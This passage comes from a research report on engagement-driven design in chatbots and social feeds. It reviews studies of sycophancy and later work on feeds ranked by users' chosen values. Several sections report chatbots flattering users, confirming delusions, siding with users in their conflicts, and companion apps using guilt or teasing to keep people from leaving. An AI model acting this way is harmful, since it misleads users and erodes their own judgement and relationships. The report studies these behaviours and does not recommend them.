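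The GPT-4o update supports the first part of the inference, because real people's approval seems to have pushed a commercial chatbot towards flattery. It provides no evidence that the chatbot singled out a minority of users. OpenAI reported that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that they did so broadly. People noticed the fault because the flattery was widespread enough for them to laugh at it. If a chatbot flattered only the people who welcomed it, few of them would complain.

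Williams and colleagues also cite a study with real people, in which Wen and co-authors found that training on human feedback could make models better at misleading paid evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues argue that users should be easier to mislead than paid evaluators, because the model has more information about them. That is plausible, but convincing someone that faulty code works is very different from encouraging them to use drugs.

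A developer could test for targeting by training two versions of a model, one with users' ratings and one without. It could then ask both versions the same questions, supplying the stored histories of people who depend on the chatbot and people who don't, and have independent experts judge the answers. If only the version trained on ratings gave dependent users worse advice than other users, the ratings would be the likely cause. Williams and colleagues note that this kind of check requires the conversations used in training, which outsiders do not have.

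### What OpenAI says it aims for

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It added that spending less time with ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Helping people do what they came for is close to serving their own ends, but OpenAI did not explain how it measures whether they have done it. It did say that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it sees returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

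By that standard, the April update would have counted as more useful than the version before it. The company's incentives also became stronger later in the year. The new default model, GPT-5, was less flattering, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman declared a "code red" in December to speed up improvements to ChatGPT.

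Staff could meet a target for the number of users by making the chatbot faster or more accurate, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI uses return visits directly as a reward signal when training its models. But the target can still affect the model if managers use it to choose between finished versions, as they reportedly did in April. Choosing this way selects for whatever brings people back, much as Krueger and colleagues' simulation favoured networks that changed their users.

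Advertising gives a company another reason to care how much people use its chatbot. OpenAI announced its plans for ads in January 2026 and promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence answers and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by 31 August its advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year and more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

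The ads themselves are optimised for what users do. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the system selects ads by expected relevance and outcomes, and that advertisers can pay by view or by click. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, advertisers pay by click or optimise for results in most campaigns. Revenue therefore depends less on how long conversations last than on how many include something to sell.

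OpenAI could keep its promise about time spent and still have a commercial reason to prefer a chatbot that people consult more often. If two versions of a model are equally accurate, but one flatters people and they open it more often, that version will create more chances to show ads, even if no ad affects its answers. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to ignore return visits when choosing between versions, as well as keep advertisers out of the answers. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* raises the more direct question of how users could trust the answers if a company tuned the model itself for advertising revenue, which OpenAI says it does not do.

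These statements cover one company. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* describes Super Bowl commercials in which Anthropic, a competitor, mocked advertising in chatbots. Those commercials aren't evidence of which signals Anthropic trains its own chatbot on.

### What outsiders can check

The average time a daily user spent on ChatGPT fell from 25.2 to 20.6 minutes between 2 March and 11 May 2026, according to estimates from the analytics firm Apptopia in Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* (2026). The fall is consistent with OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent, but people may also have switched to competitors or got their answers faster. OpenAI could also have been trying to increase time spent and failed.

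Researchers can also test a model after its release by asking it questions. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Such tests can reveal open flattery or poor advice, but they are less likely to find behaviour that depends on a user's history unless the testers build up similar histories first.

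Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* reports trials in which outside firms verify for advertisers that their ads are kept out of unsuitable conversations. The firms do not examine how OpenAI trained the model that writes the answers above the ads.

Users have no comparable check on the reward signals, their weights or the results OpenAI uses to decide which version to release. The public knows about these mainly from OpenAI's explanations after a visible failure and from employees who spoke to reporters. An auditor with access to the release records could compare the versions OpenAI chose with those it rejected, and count how often it chose the version that brought people back over the one its experts preferred.

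## How chatbot use affects people's own judgement and choices

Outsiders cannot see how a company trained its chatbot, but they can study the people who use it. A chatbot that flatters Ines about her plan to sell dal from a van does her little harm if she laughs off the praise and asks an accountant. It may do more harm if she comes to rely on its opinion of her plans, friends and quarrels.

### Delegating a task or a judgement

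Suppose Ines asks a chatbot to fill in her application for a street-trading licence. She has already decided to trade and can check the form before she sends it. Delegating this task helps her achieve her own goal and saves her an afternoon.

She has also quarrelled with her brother, who wouldn't lend her money for the van, and she asks the chatbot whether to forgive him. The answer depends on what she thinks brothers and sisters owe each other. If she accepts the chatbot's verdict without considering that, she has given up a judgement that only she can make according to her own values. Many requests fall between the licence and the quarrel. Writing a message to her brother, for example, is partly a task, but the wording determines how much she concedes.

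In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) try to measure when chatbot use goes wrong in this way. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her values, or her actions conflict with those values. By values they mean principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences.

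Under this definition, neither losing a skill nor deferring to an expert is a harm in itself. Someone with satellite navigation can forget how to steer by the stars and be no worse off. A patient depends on her doctor for medicines and for much of what she knows about her illness, but this disempowers her only if the doctor acts against what she considers her interests.

People form their values partly by talking to others, so asking a chatbot for a moral opinion doesn't have to mean giving up one's own. Someone who asks whether to forgive her brother might test the chatbot's argument for forgiveness against what she knows of him, and then adopt it. The transcript of her question and the chatbot's answer would look the same if she had simply obeyed.

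### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic at the time, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used language models to read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed those that were barely relevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest for three kinds of distortion, on a scale from "none" to "severe".

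A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so these ratings measure the conversation's potential to distort the person's beliefs, judgements or actions. Opus also checked for signs that this had happened, such as the person expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
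|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the chatbot | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column includes conversations with moderate potential, so its figures are not a subset of the severe cases. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, 0.076 per cent is about 1,140 and 0.018 per cent is about 270.

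Moderate cases are more common than severe ones. The researchers examined 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs (at least 0.5 per cent of the sample), 7,883 for value judgements (at least 0.5 per cent) and 13,172 for actions (at least 0.9 per cent). When moderate cases are included, action distortion is the most common of the three, because many more people hand over a few significant decisions than hand over most of them.

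The potential for distortion varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5 per cent of those on health and on society and culture. The share was below 1 per cent for software development, which accounted for roughly 40 per cent of use. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk for someone who mainly discusses relationships with a chatbot.

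The chatbot usually risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with what the user already suspected. In some of the severe cases, it agreed that relatives or intelligence agencies were following the user, or that the user was a prophet. It rarely invented facts outright. Most of these conversations escalated as the user built on each confirmation.

In the conversations about values, people asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and the chatbot gave a firm verdict on someone it knew only from the user's account. In the conversations about actions, it most often wrote complete messages for people to send to partners, relatives or employers. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and messages. They rarely challenged the verdicts, but objected somewhat more often to advice about what to do.

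Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a service had 100 million conversations a day and the same rate as Claude, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. But that rate comes from one week of one product's use, and other chatbots respond differently and attract different users.

### How well a model can recognise the problem

Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only when the human rating was "severe". The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe on any of the scales. The researchers accept that their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

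Regret is an imperfect sign of distortion too. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent messages that the chatbot drafted or coached them through, and many wished they hadn't. Some said the message "wasn't me", which suggests it misrepresented them. But people can also regret an honest message because it ended a relationship, or be glad they sent a dishonest one because it saved the relationship.

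Other people never express regret in the same conversation, perhaps because they close the app or still believe what the chatbot told them. Most people who had acted on a distorted belief continued to hold it. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider their figures for actual distortion a likely lower bound. We can infer very little from the absence of cases for value judgements, since a person whose judgement has changed will tend to assess what happened using the changed judgement.

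### Ratings that come before the consequences

Anthropic keeps conversations longer if users have rated them, so Sharma and colleagues could use rated conversations to look further back. They classified more than 500,000, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over the period, rising sharply around June 2025, but remained below 10 per cent. Signs of actual distortion also increased that summer, then declined towards the end of the period.

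The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it developed over several months, and a new model would probably have caused a sudden jump. Personal subjects became more common, but this can't fully explain the rise, because distortion potential also increased within those subjects. People may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot. They may also have complained less about simple failures as the models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those that people rate. The data can't separate these explanations.

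In the same conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often when the potential for distortion was moderate or severe than they did in the average rated conversation, whether it was their beliefs, value judgements or actions that might be distorted. When there were signs that a distortion had actually happened, the ratings depended on whether users had noticed it. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs were still rated above average. Those with distorted actions or value judgements, where users often expressed regret, were rated well below average.

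A system trained on these ratings would therefore learn to avoid the harms that users recognise before they rate, and might learn to repeat the harms they don't recognise by then. Delaying the rating would help only partly. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether their partner is manipulative. A firm verdict would get a thumbs-up from 800 of them, and a reply that helps them work out what they want would get one from 650. Within a month, 50 of the 800 regret acting on the verdict. If the company asked everyone again, the verdict would still get more thumbs-ups, 750 to 650, because the harm affects only a few people and the ratings are averaged over everyone.

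However, Sharma and colleagues didn't see how the same person would rate two different answers. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and someone who wanted reassurance might have liked a more careful answer just as much. The researchers acknowledge that the higher ratings may also reflect a considered wish to leave some decisions to somebody else.

The researchers came closer to testing the effect on training with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Theirs had been trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. They selected 360 artificial prompts that were especially likely to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then used the preference model to pick the best answer from progressively larger sets, because the choice depends more on what the model rewards as the set grows.

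Choosing from larger sets hardly changed the share of disempowering answers. This is better than the thumbs ratings alone would suggest, but the preference model still did little to correct the problem. The test differs from real use because Claude models wrote the prompts and answers and decided which answers were disempowering.

### Advice that takes the user's side

To find out whether an answer changes someone's judgement, researchers need to give similar people different answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 language models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed what users had done or planned to do.

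The study tested models on three collections of text. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action described 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 per cent higher. The second collection was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The third was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature, and the models endorsed 47 per cent of them.

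Cheng and colleagues summarise this by saying that models endorse users 49 per cent more often than people do. The figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, since it is the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, the models endorsed about 87 per cent of the actions in the general requests, more than twice the human rate.

These rates count only answers that clearly approve or disapprove, and many do neither. For the harmful acts, the typical model clearly approved or disapproved in 1,432 of its 6,560 answers, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a tenth of the total. A chatbot that helps with a bad plan without comment also lends it some support, and the researchers report similar results when they count such implicit approval. A language model labelled these answers too, after the researchers had checked its labels against people's.

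Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit readers had blamed them, and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the reply or chatbot supported them.

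| Outcome | First experiment, imagined conflict | Second experiment, imagined conflict | Third experiment, real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Perceived quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these differences are statistically significant. They are smallest for real conflicts, where people know more than the chatbot and have had time to form an opinion. In those conflicts, willingness to repair fell by about 10 per cent (confidence interval −0.75 to −0.22). People also trusted the supportive chatbot 6 to 9 per cent more. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent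 of those who had received support.

In the first experiment, whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like made no significant difference to people's judgement of the conflict. In the second, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Participants trusted the source less when they were told it was an AI system, but the reply influenced them just as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to reduce its influence.

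These experiments give stronger reason to worry about ratings than Claude's feedback data does, because the researchers randomly assigned which kind of answer each person got. People preferred the answers that left them less willing to make amends.

### Who was right about the quarrel

The experiments have no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues say they tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The gap between the groups could therefore come from support making people surer of themselves, criticism making them doubt themselves, or both. If Ines had never asked a chatbot about her brother, she might have been as sure of herself as the people whose chatbot agreed with them.

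We also don't know that the people who refused to apologise were wrong. In the first two experiments, Reddit readers had judged the case, but by the norms of one online community. For the third, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same title that they deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Some participants may have been right, and the critical chatbot may have persuaded some people to make apologies they didn't owe.

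The result still matters for agency, because people's conclusions about their quarrels depended on which chatbot they had. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the quarrels were on average alike in both groups, and neither chatbot had heard the other person's side. A friend can sway someone in the same way, but the friend may know both people, and Ines would probably discount the opinion of a friend who always agreed with her. Participants, though, often described the supportive chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

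In an exploratory analysis, the supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's view, which may help explain how this happens. A chatbot that asked Ines how her brother might describe the quarrel would give her more to consider in judging it, whether or not she then apologised. Neither chatbot in the experiment had instructions to help people reach their own view.

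The researchers measured intentions straight after a single exchange. They did not follow participants to see who apologised, whether the relationships suffered, or whether people came back to the chatbot as they said they would. Several of the models in the first part of the study, including GPT-4o, are now old.

### Use, loneliness and dependence

The rating scale in the Claude study distinguishes people who keep returning to a chatbot because they find it useful from people who have trouble managing without it. At the lower end, someone uses the chatbot as one resource among many and functions normally without it. At the upper end, someone says they cannot get through the day without it. The researchers examined 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, in some of which people asked whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the 3,850, the user seemed to have nobody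 else to turn to.

Such people may have become isolated by relying on a chatbot, or may rely on it because they were isolated. A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab was better suited to studying cause and effect. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who sent ChatGPT more than 300,000 messages over four weeks, or about 11 per person a day. The trial randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. It measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

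The revised version of the paper reports no significant effect of any of the assigned conditions on these outcomes. The first version, from March 2025, described some advantages of voice over text that faded with heavy use. Those earlier findings are not a sound basis for recommending one kind of chatbot over another.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. But the researchers did not randomise the amount of use. Loneliness may have led people to talk to ChatGPT more, so the finding does not show that heavy use causes loneliness or dependence. Allcott and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of phone apps by paying a random group to cut down. A similar experiment could test whether talking to a chatbot less makes people less dependent on it, and whether their use stays lower after the payments end.

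Everyone in the ChatGPT trial used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show what would have happened without one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) made that comparison. Its 183 participants spent 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The study found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships, though modest effects would be hard to detect in a sample of this size.

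There is also some evidence of benefit. Earlier research by De Freitas and co-authors found that talking to an AI companion can reduce loneliness because people feel heard. A person who turns to a chatbot on a bad evening and feels better has got what she wanted. The available trials give no reason to advise her against it, but none has lasted long enough to show the effects of doing this for a year.

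### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

On a companion app, a user talks to an artificial friend, partner or character. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when someone tries to leave. Many of the companies earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they have a commercial reason to prolong conversations.

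The researchers first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. In three sets of conversations, 11.5 to 23.2 per cent contained a farewell, and the share exceeded half in some of the longest conversations. These farewells are a clearer sign of what the user wants than most behavioural data. Ines's viewing on a video app is only indirect evidence of whether she has had enough, but someone who writes to a chatbot that she has to go has said so directly.

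De Freitas and colleagues then tested how six apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai, responded to 1,200 farewells. In 37 per cent of cases, the app used one of six emotional tactics. Some replies played on guilt about leaving so soon, and others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie the companion had just taken. GPT-4o played the user, although the working paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". Each conversation had only four exchanges before the goodbye, so the figure may not apply to people who have talked to the same companion for months.

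In experiments with 3,300 American adults, people who received such replies did up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye as people who did not. Most people do very little after a goodbye, so the absolute increase may be small. If they normally sent an average of 0.2 further messages, for example, 14 times as many would be 2.8.

People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. Someone who writes back to object to a clingy message still adds to the engagement figures, much as an angry reply on X does. Participants also found the tactics manipulative and said they were more likely to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

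Of all these cases, this is the clearest conflict between engagement and what the user has decided. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, an impulse keeps a user in a session after she would have left if she had chosen deliberately. Here the user has already said she is leaving, and the app responds by provoking an impulse to stay. She may lose only a minute or two, but she has less control over when a conversation ends if she has to argue her way out of it.

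It is less clear whether a behaviour-based objective produced these replies. A company could write them into a character's instructions, or train its model on conversations that people continued. A language model might also imitate how lovers part in fiction. The audit recorded what the apps wrote but not why. A company's internal records could settle this, especially if they showed that it had compared versions of a companion by how long people stayed.

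### Noticing a gradual change

People find an app's needy goodbye message annoying because they can see what the app is doing. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about changes that people don't notice. Their paper proposes a framework and contains no new data. They suggest that someone who repeatedly discusses a subject with an agreeable chatbot may gradually ask narrower questions, check less and feel more certain without learning anything new. They call this "drift".

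The studies of chatbot advice would have trouble detecting drift, if it exists, because Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately and Cheng and colleagues observed one exchange per person. Researchers would need to follow the same people for months and compare them with others whose chatbot was less agreeable. They could periodically ask both groups to judge new conflicts without help, to see whether people's own judgement had changed or only their willingness to accept advice.

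Lopez-Lopez and colleagues recommend habits that might help. Before a conversation with real consequences, users would decide whether they want a tool or an adviser. During it, they would ask for the strongest argument against their view, and stop if they kept rewording the same question. Before acting, they would check with an independent source, more carefully when more is at stake.

These habits leave the decision with the user, which is an advantage over having the chatbot decide when she needs protection. But they depend on her suspecting that something might be wrong, and people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments tended to find the flattering chatbot fair. They also take effort, which she turned to the chatbot to save. Ines might well check the chatbot's advice about her trading licence but not think to check its opinion of her brother.

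## Feeds ranked by something other than engagement

Careful habits leave users to protect themselves and don't change the software's objective. A company could instead change what its software ranks by. Researchers and companies have tried ranking by values that users choose, goals for society and predicted survey answers. They have also tried limiting the reach of the most extreme accounts.

### A feed ranked by chosen values

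Some of the researchers who compared X's feed with people's values have also built a feed that ranks posts by the same 19 values. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, use GPT-4o to score each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value. The user sets a weight for each value with a slider, from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). The program then calculates:

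score = Σ w(value) × strength of that value in the post

Posts with equal scores keep the order X gave them. An engagement ranking also adds up weighted numbers, but here the user chooses the weights, and the program does not predict the user's reactions. In an invented example, Ines sets caring to 1, nature to 0.5 and wealth to −1, and leaves the other sliders at 0.

| Post | Caring | Nature | Wealth | Score |
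|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours cook for a sick friend | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Volunteers clean up a river | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Dal recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How to get rich with a food van | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 |

The recipe ranks third, even if Ines opened the app to find it. The scores measure the values a post expresses, which may have little to do with whether the post is useful to her. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that re-ranking made every group of values more prominent, because posts that express values strongly moved up.

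A post that opposes a value also scores 0 for it. A post mocking the river clean-up gets the same nature score as the recipe, so Ines's nature slider can't push it down.

To check the labels, the researchers used 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. GPT-4o's scores differed from the human consensus by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.07 for an individual rater. The model was therefore about as reliable as a single rater, though individual raters are not very reliable at judging a post's values.

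### Recognising a feed and wanting it

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X answered a questionnaire about their values. For each of four values they held strongly, they saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts drawn from their own For You feed. One was in X's order and the other ranked posts by that value. Participants correctly identified the feed with more of the value 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their accuracy was 90 per cent for caring but 47 per cent, no better than chance, for avoiding upsetting other people.

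In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and then tried to pick out the resulting feed. Those who had moved one slider succeeded 72.6 per cent of the time. Most people care about several values at once, but those who had moved more than one slider succeeded less often, 61.5 per cent of the time. If people who couldn't tell the feeds apart guessed, and were right half the time, then people recognised their feed in about 45 per cent of comparisons after moving one slider and 23 per cent after moving several.

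Neither experiment tested which feed people would rather read. Both showed that the sliders had a visible effect, which users need in order to control a feed, but not that the effect was an improvement. Each person also took part in only one session.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues then compared 188 of the re-ranked feeds with X's order, using Kendall's τ:

τ = share of pairs of posts in the same order − share in the opposite order

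The average τ was 0.06, which means the two rankings agreed on about 53 per cent of pairs. The researchers conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values people want to see. That goes too far, because any order unrelated to X's, even an alphabetical one, would give a τ near zero. X had also already selected all of these posts for the user. The result shows that ranking by values would change the order of a feed a great deal, but not that people would find it better.

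People's slider settings also matched their questionnaire answers only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.39. Some may have found the sliders hard to use, and others may not want a feed to mirror what they value most in life.

### Turning down the most extreme accounts

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds for its users, so researchers can control the whole ranking. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment that William Brady and co-authors published in *Nature* in May 2026. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post constantly.

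| Outcome | Engagement feed | Chronological feed | Feed with less from extreme users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic political posts | More than in the chronological feed | Baseline | Fewer than in the engagement feed |
| Enjoyment of Bluesky | Lower than with the third feed after the election | Positive | Higher than with the engagement feed after the election |
| Posting, liking and sharing | No significant difference from the other feeds | No significant difference from the engagement feed | No significant difference from the engagement feed |
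| Beliefs about other users | Saw their network as more hostile to the other party | Baseline | Judged more accurately what others found acceptable |

The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the post-election figure for political posts alone at 57.3 per cent. Unexpectedly, people with the engagement feed underestimated others' tolerance of toxic posts, perhaps because they saw so many arguments about such posts.

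The two descriptions of the third feed differ. Northwestern University says that it made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. According to Kellogg Insight, it reduced the visibility of certain accounts without evaluating content, and toxicity fell as a result. If Kellogg Insight is right, the experiment shows that a few people produce much of the hostility in a feed, whereas under Northwestern's description toxicity may have fallen simply because the software was programmed to reduce it.

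Brady argues that the trade-off between reducing divisive content and keeping users may be overstated. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the engagement feed did not significantly increase engagement. Platforms' own rankings increase engagement much more. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing them in the 2020 Meta experiment cut the time people spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. A company would need to know how the third feed compares with a commercial ranking, but neither university account gives figures for time spent.

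### Six months on three platforms

A larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), did compare new rankings with commercial ones. It assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to the platforms' usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, which a browser extension delivered from September 2024 to February 2025. Two alternatives reordered posts and comments to favour qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also pushed down insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value and the other with posts that contradicted party stereotypes. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

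On average, the five new rankings cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 on X. If the figure for X is right, X's own ranking was not maximising the time people spent there, and a company in that position could reduce hostility without reducing use. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who spent less time there may have spent more on their phones.

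The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, close to what Piccardi and colleagues found on X. The effect on the broader index of polarisation was small, at 0.027 standard deviations, and only just statistically significant. The index was one of ten main outcomes, so chance could explain this result, but all five rankings moved the index in the same direction. The researchers found no effect on well-being.

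People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes, which Stray and colleagues suggest may have removed posts people found valuable. The researchers chose the goal of reducing hostility between parties without asking users, though many may share it. A feed ranked for a goal that is better for society than engagement can still suit its users less well.

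### Asking some users and predicting the rest

Platforms can ask people directly about the posts they see. Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom worked at Pinterest or LinkedIn, summarise a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Five of the platforms said they already used surveys about individual items to train models that predict everyone's answers. A platform can show a survey to a random sample of users, whereas clicks come mostly from the most active ones. But the predictions can be poor. At one platform, their correlation with people's real answers was typically about 0.2, so they explained only about 4 per cent of the variation.

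The most detailed disclosure is Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). Facebook asked randomly chosen viewers how well a short video matched their interests. When its earlier rules had identified a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time. A model trained on the answers raised that figure to 63.2 per cent. In a test with more than 10 million users, adding the model's predictions to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4 per cent and total engagement by 5.2 per cent.

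The rise in ratings is partly circular, because the new ranking was optimising predicted answers to the same kind of question. But Meta had no obvious need to choose between satisfaction and engagement. Its old ranking reflected people's preferences poorly, and correcting this improved both. Meta also claims that more people kept using the product, but gives no figure.

A company can also survey users about its own goal instead of theirs. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a question Meta tested in 18 countries, which asked users how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like the one shown. The answers were better than clicks and likes at predicting whether people came back the next day, and better than answers about whether a video had been worth their time. Using them in the ranking improved retention in a 14-day test.

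Ines could honestly answer "very likely" about the comedy sketches while wishing that she wouldn't. So if a platform tries several questions and keeps the one that best predicts return visits, ranking by people's answers may not serve their own ends any better. A company can also look for an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial decision to demote certain posts, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

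### Controls that few people use

Sliders and "see less" buttons avoid some of these problems because the user decides when to use them, but most people never do. At most platforms in the workshop, only a few per cent of users changed anything about their ranking beyond which accounts they followed. The default matters far more. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72 per cent of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35 per cent left the numbers hidden when that was the default.

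If a platform offered 19 value sliders, its choice of starting positions would therefore determine most people's feeds. Prompts can help, and one platform used them to increase the use of its controls as much as tenfold. The controls can also benefit people who never touch them. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook used people's clicks on the X in the corner of a post to predict what others would dislike. Adding this prediction to the ranking raised the "worth your time" score for posts by 3.3 per cent and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent. The European Commission wants TikTok to give explicit choices more weight, and predictions like Facebook's would be one way to do this for users who seldom make such choices.

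Once a control affects other people's feeds, however, some users will exploit it. People already report posts or block accounts to reduce the reach of opponents. Platforms respond by capping the effect of such signals or giving less weight to users they don't trust. Users could exploit value labels too. For example, someone selling saucepans could add a few lines about caring for one's family so that the post is labelled as expressing that value.

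A feed that closely follows a user's stated values may stop showing her anything else. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far any user can move a value from what is normal in the population. That would keep feeds more varied but take away some of the control the sliders were meant to provide. A slider that returned to its starting position every few months unless the user renewed her setting would be less restrictive but take more effort.

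### Whether the conflict shrinks over time

*Ranking by Engagement* (2023) says that platforms' leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a substantial amount of engagement to gain more daily users. If users eventually leave a feed that serves them badly, the company's interests should move closer to theirs over a long enough period.

Cunningham and colleagues report two cases that support this. YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality measures, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

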